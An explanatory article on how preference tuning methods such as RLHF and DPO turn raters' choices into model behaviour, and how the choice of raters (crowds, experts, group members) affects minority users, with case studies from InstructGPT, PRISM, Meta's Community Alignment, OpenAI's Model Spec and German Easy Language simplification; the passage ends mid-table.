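# Whose preferences to tune a language model to when it serves a particular group of users

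## How people's ratings set a model's target

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of existing text, a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant, because continuing a text is different from answering a person. Further training makes it a better assistant, and much of that training depends on people who read two answers to the same question and say which is better. Researchers call these people annotators or raters, and they call the records of their choices preference data.

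A general-purpose chatbot serves a wide mix of people, while some models serve a narrower group. For example, a model might rewrite official letters for people with intellectual disabilities, describe photographs to blind people or offer counselling. The developer of such a model must decide whose idea of a good answer to train on, because the users, the professionals who serve them and the outsiders who might stand in for them do not always want the same thing. How much this decision matters depends on how training turns ratings into behaviour.

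### From example answers to preferences

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the sequence that much later work has followed. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to a range of prompts and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters pick the one they prefer. In the last step, preference tuning, the developer adjusts the model to give answers of the preferred kind more often. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. Ouyang and colleagues, who relied on about 40 contractors, acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of "a specific group of people" and no broader notion of human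 values.

### The Bradley-Terry model and DPO

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs a rule that connects choices with some measure of quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, called rewards, for two answers to the same prompt. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The formula can also be inverted to calculate the gap between scores from how often raters choose A over B. The gap equals the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), which is positive when raters choose A more often and negative when they choose B more often. Because predictions depend only on this gap, adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change them. Comparisons can therefore rank two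 answers but can't show whether both are bad.

One way to use the formula is to train a reward model, a second network that gives an answer to a prompt a single score. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It also penalizes the language model for drifting from the version produced by SFT. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time, and whatever a minority of raters preferred disappears from the output.

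Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For each comparison the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

−log σ( β × [ log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, w is the answer the rater chose and l is the one she rejected. π(w|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer w to prompt x. π_ref is the same probability for the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. Each ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. The logarithm of the ratio, multiplied by β, takes the place of r in the Bradley-Terry formula. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss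 is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Comparisons that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update.

The constant β sets how closely the new model must stay to the reference model. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the new model's odds of giving it rather than the other must be e^(1/β) times the reference model's odds. That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

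### What pooling does to a smaller group

Neither formula has a term for the rater. As *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out, RLHF and DPO both assume that a single reward function captures the interests of the whole population. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the model as input, such as the rater's identity.

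Suppose raters compare a detailed answer with a plain one. Nine in ten belong to a group whose members choose the detailed answer with probability 0.7, and the rest choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64, so the tuned model favours detail for everyone.

| Ratings used for tuning | Rate of choosing detail | Log-odds | Detailed answers after ideal tuning, β = 0.1 |
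|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group only | 0.70 | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| Smaller group only | 0.10 | −2.2 | practically none |
| Everyone pooled | 0.64 | 0.58 | 99.7% |

The last column follows from a result of Slocum and colleagues, who prove that, at the optimum of either RLHF or DPO, the probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. They calculate that, at β = 0.1, if 80 per cent of raters prefer an answer, the model gives it 99.9999 per cent of the time. (The table assumes a reference model that gives either answer equally often, and a training run only approximates the optimum.) The smaller group therefore loses out at both stages, because pooling turns its clear preference for plainness into a mild preference for detail, and tuning then makes the model give the detailed answer almost every time.

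Adding a few more raters from the smaller group would not help much, since at these rates they would have to exceed a third of the total before the pooled preference reversed. A different average would not help much either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes the mean of the groups' own rewards as a natural choice for a single shared model, but weighting the two log-odds by group size still leaves a gap of about 0.54 in favour of detail. Any model that gives everyone the same answer will give some users the wrong one.

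Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of these customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the tuned chatbot mentions it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they may need to afford college.

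### Tuning to a group and tuning to a person

Developers can learn a separate reward for the people a model serves. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the reward of a personalised model as r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and u is the user, and look for the model that does best for each user. But one person rarely gives enough feedback to learn from, so developers can let u stand for a group instead, assuming that its members want similar things. Some groups share a preference only in a particular situation. For example, people who open a therapy chatbot may all want it to behave like a therapist, even if they differ in other ways.

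A group variant is a version of the model that a developer tunes on or conditions on one group's feedback. It still pools differing preferences, though on a smaller scale, because the members of any group differ too. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show that a model can match an overall average while being wrong about each group. If two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a model that predicts 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second still matches the overall rate of 0.5 exactly. Dividing people into finer groups can make estimates less reliable, since an estimate for people of one age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate for one gender. Wu and Bodhwani also treat individual personalisation as a separate goal. A system can predict one user's choices well without reliably predicting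 a population's, and a model that fits a population may not suit any particular member of it.

### Five decisions about raters

To turn the preferences of the people a model serves into training comparisons, a developer must decide whom to recruit, what to show them, what to ask them, which answers to let them choose between, and how to combine their choices when they disagree. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* treats these decisions as value judgements, whether or not the developer notices making them.

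Recruitment comes down to four sources of judgement:

- **Members of the target group**, who judge answers for themselves.
- **Expert annotators**, such as text simplification specialists or therapists, who judge professionally on the group's behalf.
- **Stand-in annotators**, who belong to neither category and judge in the group's place, as when a sighted person rates image descriptions meant for blind people.
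- **A general crowd**, which rates answers with no particular group in mind.

Members of the group know what helps them, but they may be few, and giving feedback may be hard for them. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, report that people with intellectual disabilities can have trouble both reading complex text and expressing an opinion about it. Researchers have therefore tended to consult them only at the final evaluation, if at all, and to train simplification models on material that experts curated. Gao and colleagues collected ratings from both experts and people with intellectual disabilities and kept the two sets separate, which makes it possible to check whether the two groups want the same thing. Stand-ins are easier to find, but they have to guess at needs they do not share. A general crowd is even easier to assemble,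 but for a minority it carries the same risk as in the pooling example.

Who answers also depends on how the developer asks. In Stanford's running example, an assistant for conference reviewers learns mostly from those who submit long reviews on time. Senior academics with light teaching loads supply more of the data, so the assistant comes to suit them. They then use it more, and their share of the data grows.

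Raters can object only to problems they can see. Someone comparing two simplified sentences without the original can judge how easily each reads, but cannot tell that one has dropped half the content. The wording of the question matters as much. In a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters of one part looked for the more helpful and honest answer, while raters of another part looked for the answer that did not go along with a harmful request. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that when a reward model is trained on both parts together, the data does not show which instruction each rater was following.

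Raters can also choose only among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points to decades of research on opinion polls in which the preselection of candidates strongly affected what pollsters concluded about a population. If both answers run to six paragraphs, a rater who wants two short sentences has no way to ask for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled preference learning, in the ideal case of unlimited data, ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others in the pool. Changing the pool can therefore reorder the answers that remain. The candidates usually come from the SFT model, so the people who wrote the example answers also influence the result. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that DPO's implied reward becomes unreliable for answers to which the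 reference model gives very little probability, which suggests that preference ratings are a weak way to introduce a style absent from the examples.

The last decision is how to merge raters' verdicts. Developers often give several raters the same pair and keep only the majority's verdict. In the pooling example, a majority vote among three randomly drawn raters turns a rate of 0.64 into 0.70 before tuning begins. Keeping every verdict avoids that increase, but it does not restore the minority's preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models both ways and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each of two datasets. Either way, the gap between the models' scores for two answers was about as large when raters had split as when they had agreed.

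### Noise or real difference

Whether merging ratings does harm depends on why raters disagree, and researchers usually begin by measuring how much they disagree. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because two people who both nearly always choose the longer answer will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers. Both choose the detailed answer in 60 pairs, both choose the plain one in 10, and they split over the other 30, 15 each way. They agree 70 per cent of the time. Each chose the detailed answer in 75 pairs, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.70 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.20. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

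Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters and allows missing ratings, which matters when some raters tire or skip items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the following example, D stands for the detailed answer and P for the plain one.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | D | D | P | P |
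| Rater 2 | D | D | P | (none) |
| Rater 3 | D | (none) | D | P |

The raters disagree only on pair 3, where two of the three ways to match up raters give a disagreement. That pair has 3 of the 10 ratings, so observed disagreement is 3/10 × 2/3 = 0.20. Two ratings drawn at random from the ten (six D, four P) would differ with probability 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or about 0.63. Social scientists commonly ask for at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

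Preference data usually fall well short of such standards. Using a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, Zhang and colleagues report 0.27 for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 answer pairs with four raters each, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. A low kappa can arise because a minority has a firm and distinct preference or because nobody cares much, and kappa alone cannot distinguish the two. The mixed crowd in the pooling example contains such a minority, whereas a uniform crowd in which each person chooses detail with probability 0.64 contains only people with weak preferences. Two people drawn at random from either crowd agree 54 per cent of the time. If the answers appear in random order on the left and right of the screen, chance agreement on the side chosen is 50 per cent, so kappa is about 0.08 in both crowds.

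Researchers differ on why raters disagree in real data. Zhang and colleagues examined by hand samples of answer pairs that had divided raters, and attributed over 75 per cent of the disagreements to matters such as verbosity, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Verbosity was a factor in 38 per cent of cases in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2, and errors in the answers were a factor in 14 and 24 per cent. These causes are the researchers' own judgements, and they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of about 0.59). Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 per cent rate of disagreement between raters in Anthropic's dataset and note that other researchers attribute much of it to random noise. If that is right, giving the majority some extra weight helps, because it averages out mistakes.

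*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the variation in people's labels into what each rater takes the right answer to be, how hard the item is for everyone, each rater's stable habits, and passing noise within one person. Only the last is noise in the everyday sense; *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists inattention, fatigue and ambiguous instructions among its sources. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found stable habits among four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.31 to 0.41, and they used the labels at different rates, with one choosing "neutral" more often than the others.

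The practical test is to show the same person the same pair again. Agreement between people is called inter-annotator agreement, and a person's agreement with herself is called intra-annotator agreement. In the uniform crowd, both are 54 per cent. In the mixed crowd, people agree with themselves about 60 per cent of the time, and members of the smaller group do so 82 per cent of the time, so a difference shows up when pairs are repeated that is not visible in the pooled figure. Repetition does not catch every kind of carelessness, because a tired rater who always picks the answer on the left will agree with herself perfectly unless the developer swaps the order the second time.

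## Who rated the general-purpose model: from OpenAI's contractors to multi-country datasets

Users of a general chatbot seldom learn whose ratings shaped it. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early exception. In 2022, some months before it launched ChatGPT, the company published how it chose InstructGPT's raters, where some of them came from and how often they agreed.

### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a supplier of labelled data. It wanted people who could spot harmful text and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but for legal reasons it could not hire on demographic criteria. Ouyang and colleagues relied instead on a screening test with four parts:

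- Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, and the researchers compared the results with their own markings.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with themselves.
- Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

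The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement on the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. A candidate whose idea of an offensive or useful answer differed from theirs was therefore less likely to be hired.

Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22 per cent each and Americans 17 per cent. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nine in ten had a university degree. These figures are rough, since one reply changes each by about five percentage points. The published results do not cover disability, so it is unknown whether anyone with a reading difficulty or visual impairment took part.

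The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement on a two-way choice is 50 per cent. A second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 per cent. This group supplied no training data but preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did. The researchers also split the training contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the four training groups with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of contractors in the remaining group with 69.6 per cent accuracy. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than particular contractors' preferences. But both sets of raters came from the same labour market, and Ouyang and colleagues say that broader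 groups of users need further study.

According to the paper, the model was aligned to the preferences of OpenAI's researchers and customers as well as those of the contractors. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. Customers from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees supplied most of the prompts for the rankings. A customer's interests can conflict with those of the people who use its product, for example if it wants to keep them on its platform for as long as possible. The contractors could not see the setting in which anyone would use an answer.

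Ouyang and colleagues concluded that nobody can train one system to suit everyone's preferences. For most comparisons, they collected a rating from only one contractor, so the data rarely showed where people disagreed. They suggested that, for text that particularly affects a minority group, a developer might give more weight to raters from that group. They also proposed models that a developer could condition on the preferences of certain groups, or could easily fine-tune or prompt to represent them, so that groups with different values could use different models. They foresaw that someone would have to decide which groups' preferences to use, that every group would need a way to be represented or to opt out, and that a model built for one group could still affect everybody else.

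### What changes when different people choose

To test whether other raters would have chosen differently, researchers need to know who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, using 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. They included samples matched to census data in Britain and the United States, and smaller groups from 33 other national studies. All spoke English, and the sample as a whole still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

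Participants first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. Almost all valued factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were far more divided over whether it mattered that a model aligned with their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). They then held up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community.

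Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, in 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation. Unlike a comparison, a slider can record that every answer was bad. But rating with a slider takes more effort, and one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

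The models' ranking varied with who rated them and what the conversation was about. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among American participants, Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and badly in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. OpenAI's models ranked much lower than in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models, although visitors there ask more about coding and practical tasks. Some of the regional shifts may be due to chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 participants also varied considerably. Refusals lowered a model's ratings and longer answers raised them, but such features of style explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

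Kirk and colleagues also simulated a developer's choice of raters. They drew a small sample of participants, selected the model those participants rated highest on average, and then calculated how well that model suited a wider population. They repeated this many times with representative samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with samples of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

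Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that served the population worse, and narrower samples often were too. For the American population, a representative sample of 100 people was at least as likely as a sample of 100 men to choose a model that reached any given level of average satisfaction. A sample of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative sample did, but its choices left non-white participants worse off. White participants presumably dominated the average because they were the larger group, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the white sample.

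No group of raters could have picked a model that suited most people. The best model for the American sample was a participant's first choice in only 45 per cent of cases when it appeared beside three others picked at random, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Participants chose among finished models, so the experiment does not measure what would happen if a developer tuned a model on their ratings. Kirk and colleagues also doubt that satisfaction is always the right goal, since some participants wanted humanlike models despite evidence that these can cause harm.

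### Preferences that no answer on offer satisfies

Recruiting diverse raters achieves little if the answers they see are all alike. Researchers at Meta give the example of a person who tells a chatbot she is struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, a religious rater has to choose between them on other grounds, such as warmth or length. That choice looks the same as one made by someone who wanted a secular reply, so recruiting more religious raters would not reveal their preference.

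*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* measures how common the problem is by comparing people with models. The polling company YouGov recruited about 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers to each in a local language. Two answers expressed opposite values, one balanced them, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

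Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from a worldwide survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's position on a dimension was their average score for it.

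In all five countries, people's positions clustered around the balanced middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The 21 language models, answering the same requests freely in English, fell almost entirely into the secular and self-expressive corner. Fifty-nine per cent of people scored below the lowest-scoring models on at least one dimension, meaning they preferred answers that were more traditional or more concerned with security than any of the models typically gave.

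The 41 per cent figure depends on some choices of method. The main analysis left out the cases in which people picked the default Llama answer, and it used GPT-4o, another language model, to classify the models' answers. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own for 80 to 91 per cent of the prepared answers. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

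Developers usually collect candidate answers by asking a model the same thing several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Averaged across the models, a set of four such answers included at least one traditional answer 15 per cent of the time and at least one survival answer 30 per cent. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, the 15 per cent figure would imply a chance of about 4 per cent each, and a developer would need about 23 answers per request to have a 60 per cent chance of including a traditional one. That is far more than a rater could sensibly compare. Raising the temperature, which controls this randomness, did not reliably help, because differently worded answers can still express the same values.

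The researchers addressed this by asking one model for all four answers at once and instructing it to make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction did not name the values the study measured.

The researchers tested whether the new candidates made preferences easier to learn. They took the opening messages from PRISM and built three sets of answers: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and a set that one Llama model wrote with the new instruction. GPT-4o rated the answers, always choosing the one closer to one of the four kinds of values. The researchers used its choices to steer two Llama models by prompting, SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method, then measured how often each steered model beat the original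 at expressing the intended value.

| How the candidates arose | Sets of four with a traditional answer | Sets of four with a survival answer | Win rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 15% | 30% | close to 50% |
| One request for diverse answers | 60% | 53% | about 70–90% |

The table's middle columns come from the everyday requests, and its last column comes from the PRISM messages. The original answers from 21 models worked no better than the table's first row suggests, so using more models did not solve the problem. Giving a single model a better instruction helped much more, which indicates that the model could write traditional answers but rarely did so by default.

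GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results. This allowed a fair comparison between sets of candidates, but it does not show that religious users, for instance, would prefer the steered models. The remedy also works only along the dimension that a developer thinks to vary. A request for diverse values might produce four answers with very different opinions but equally long sentences, which would not help someone who needs plain language. A developer therefore has to know something about a group's needs before collecting the group's ratings.

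Meta's researchers then used this method to collect real preferences in a dataset called Community Alignment. They paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. For the opening request of each conversation, raters chose among three answers written to differ and one default answer. They explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons. The median rater completed 26 conversations, against 6 in PRISM, so the dataset contains more information about each individual.

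| Preference data | Raters | Amount | Not in English | Raters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | rankings for about 33,000 prompts | about 4% | usually 1 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset | 115 | 169,352 comparisons | none | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | 1% | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | 66% | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

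When ten or more people judge the same answers, their ratings can show whether they divide into groups with different preferences, which data with one rater per prompt cannot show. The researchers balanced part of Community Alignment by age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but this would not guarantee that it included smaller groups, such as blind people.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

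The raters behind a reward model may be unknown, but a researcher can still examine which opinions it scores highly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) did this for seven publicly available reward models, using survey questions that people from many demographic groups had already answered. Yang had each model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into percentages by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Higher-scoring answers therefore receive a larger share.

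Yang then compared these shares with the answers of each group. The measure of alignment is:

alignment = average over all questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

For ordered answers, such as from "agree" to "disagree", the distance reflects how much opinion would have to move along the scale, and by how many steps. The following invented example compares two groups with a reward model that gives "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" scores of 2, 1 and 0.

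| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Alignment with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 67% | 24% | 9% | |
| Group A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.96 |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.56 |

To turn the model's shares into group B's, opinion would have to move 0.875 steps on average. The largest possible move is two steps, so alignment is 1 − 0.875/2, or about 0.56.

On PRISM, where Yang used a distance suited to unordered answers, the reward models' alignment with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. These scores depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. The order of the groups was more stable across models. Yang tested this on OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion polls with answers from 60 groups. The orders in which the seven models favoured these groups had an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means an identical order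 and 0 means no relationship.

The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well, but matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly. The reward models' rankings were most similar for income groups (a correlation of 0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80). They were much less similar for levels of education (0.42) and ethnic groups (0.30), and hardly similar at all for citizens and non-citizens (0.05).

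Yang considers the order more troubling than the absolute scores, because preference tuning depends on which answer a reward model ranks higher. If most reward models favour the same groups, a developer can't avoid the bias by switching to another. But the method may account for part of the pattern. A reward model that scores all options about equally will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group. Opinion polls also provide little information about preferences for length, tone or reading level.

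Yang tested prompts meant to steer reward models' scores towards a target group's preferences and found no evidence that they overcame the models' social biases. A likely explanation is that standard preference data does not record who made each comparison, so the models could not learn what a particular group chose. Prompting is therefore a weaker tool than tuning on the group's own ratings. In Meta's experiment, however, prompting a language model worked better when the prompt included examples of answers with the desired values, provided that the examples came from the more varied set.

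### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

People outside a company can also influence a model through its written rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave and, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, provides a shared framework for training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company first ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, but these did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives.

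For a larger effort described in August 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. For each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, they ranked four answers, rather than commenting on the Model Spec itself. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o. Participants also wrote down what they thought a good answer should contain.

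A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to its reading of the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate support for the Model Spec, because the reasoning model had earlier been trained on human preference data and may have matched participants' choices partly for that reason.

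OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the amendments. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want a model to pick up an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and practical limits. The company did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant.

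OpenAI adopted some proposals, including a clarification of its rules on political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). Participants also wanted it to allow erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences, but it held back on both. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) attributes the decision on political content to concern about political targeting. Participants had judged individual answers and had no reason to consider the effects of using the same permission to persuade voters on a large scale.

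OpenAI soon reversed its decision on erotica, saying in October 2025 that it would allow erotic content for adult users of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the change against critics, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. The new policy matched what participants had wanted, but the timing does not show that their answers caused it, and OpenAI had kept the power to decide throughout.

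The exercise focused on preferences that participants shared, because OpenAI was looking for changes to the default behaviour that everyone gets. A preference held by only a small group would have been unlikely to become a proposal. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could define several, each reflecting different values.

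## German text simplification for people with intellectual disabilities

When too few people hold a preference to change a general model's defaults, developers can still tune a variant for those people. Gao and colleagues tried to build such a variant for German speakers with intellectual disabilities. They tuned three language models to simplify German news sentences and made two versions of each, one based on the choices of people with intellectual disabilities and one on those of text simplification experts. Both groups judged the same pairs of sentences.

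Leichte Sprache, or Easy Language, is a form of German with simple vocabulary and grammar, and people with intellectual disabilities are among its main readers. Few researchers have tested automatic simplification with these readers. Gooding (2022), in *On the Ethical Considerations of Text Simplification*, looked at four recent papers that named groups such as children or people with reading disabilities as beneficiaries. Two used only automatic scores, and the other two also used human judges, three in one paper and five in the other. Gooding argued that anyone who builds a system in the name of a group should test it with that group.

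Gao and colleagues targeted the group as a whole rather than individual readers. They considered it unethical to build user profiles of people with intellectual disabilities, and noted that many jurisdictions prohibit it.

### How the sentence pairs came about

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Gao and colleagues used Austrian Press Agency news that professionals had written at two levels of difficulty, B1 (intermediate) and A2 (elementary) on the European scale of language ability. Other researchers had already matched sentences across the two levels, but some matches made sense only in the context of the whole article. One paired "But there are big differences" with "Not every vanilla ice cream contains the same amount of air." A model trained on many such pairs might start inventing facts, so Gao and colleagues filtered them out, along with nearly identical pairs. They trained on 3,600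 of the rest.

The researchers kept three SFT models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3.1, DiscoLeo (a version of Llama 3 with extra training on German) and LeoLM (a German version of Mistral). Each model wrote 20 simplifications of each of 8,000 new sentences. Thirteen proficient German speakers with a background in computational linguistics then picked pairs of simplifications by the same model. They looked for pairs that were in good German, were faithful to the original, contained equal amounts of information and simplified in different ways. The resulting dataset, HF4ATS (Human Feedback for Automatic Text Simplification), contains 3,009 pairs that at least one person from each group judged and that the researchers used for preference tuning.

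Professionals wrote the example sentences, an expert helped write the models' instructions, and computational linguists chose the sentence pairs. Readers with intellectual disabilities could therefore only choose between two sentences that other people had already found suitable.

### What the raters could and couldn't see

Fifteen people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities, whose average age was 27, took part in supervised sessions in groups of up to ten and earned 10 euros an hour. An educational coordinator read the instructions aloud and showed examples, then each participant worked alone on a tablet. The screen showed two simplifications side by side, each with a button labeled "I understand this text better." Four native speakers with expertise in text simplification also judged the pairs.

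The researchers did not show participants the original sentence, to spare them extra reading. Two of the four experts saw it, and the other two worked without it to match the participants' conditions.

Without the original, a rater can't check whether a simplification is faithful. Suppose the original reports that flood damage has delayed the council's vote on a new bridge until May. One simplification reads, "The council will vote on the new bridge in May. The vote is late because of a flood." The other reads, "The council will vote in May." A participant may well understand the shorter text better, but she can't tell whether it left out the bridge or the longer one added it.

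The people who formed the pairs had checked that each simplification followed from the original. This guards against invented content but not omissions, since a sentence that drops half the content still follows from the original. They marked almost 80 per cent of pairs as containing equal information, but both texts in such a pair may have dropped the same fact. In the other pairs, the button's wording gave participants no reason to prefer the fuller text.

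Hiding the original resembles everyday use, in which people turn to a simplified text because the original is too hard. But it means that somebody else has to check whether the simplified text keeps the original's meaning. Gooding cites a 2019 study in which automatic systems omitted 30 per cent of the critical information when they simplified clinical texts. Those systems predate today's language models, but with any system, readers who see only the simplified text can't tell what has been left out.

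### How consistent the choices were

The researchers repeated some pairs within each person's work and gave some pairs to several people. They aimed for 40 to 45 pairs of each kind per person and randomized the order of the two texts every time.

| | Participants with intellectual disabilities | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-annotator agreement (kappa) | −0.045 to 0.300 | 0.376 to 0.755 |
| Inter-annotator agreement (alpha) | −0.016 to 0.019 | 0.248 to 0.536 |
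| Choices of the left-hand text | 36.65% | 47.44% |
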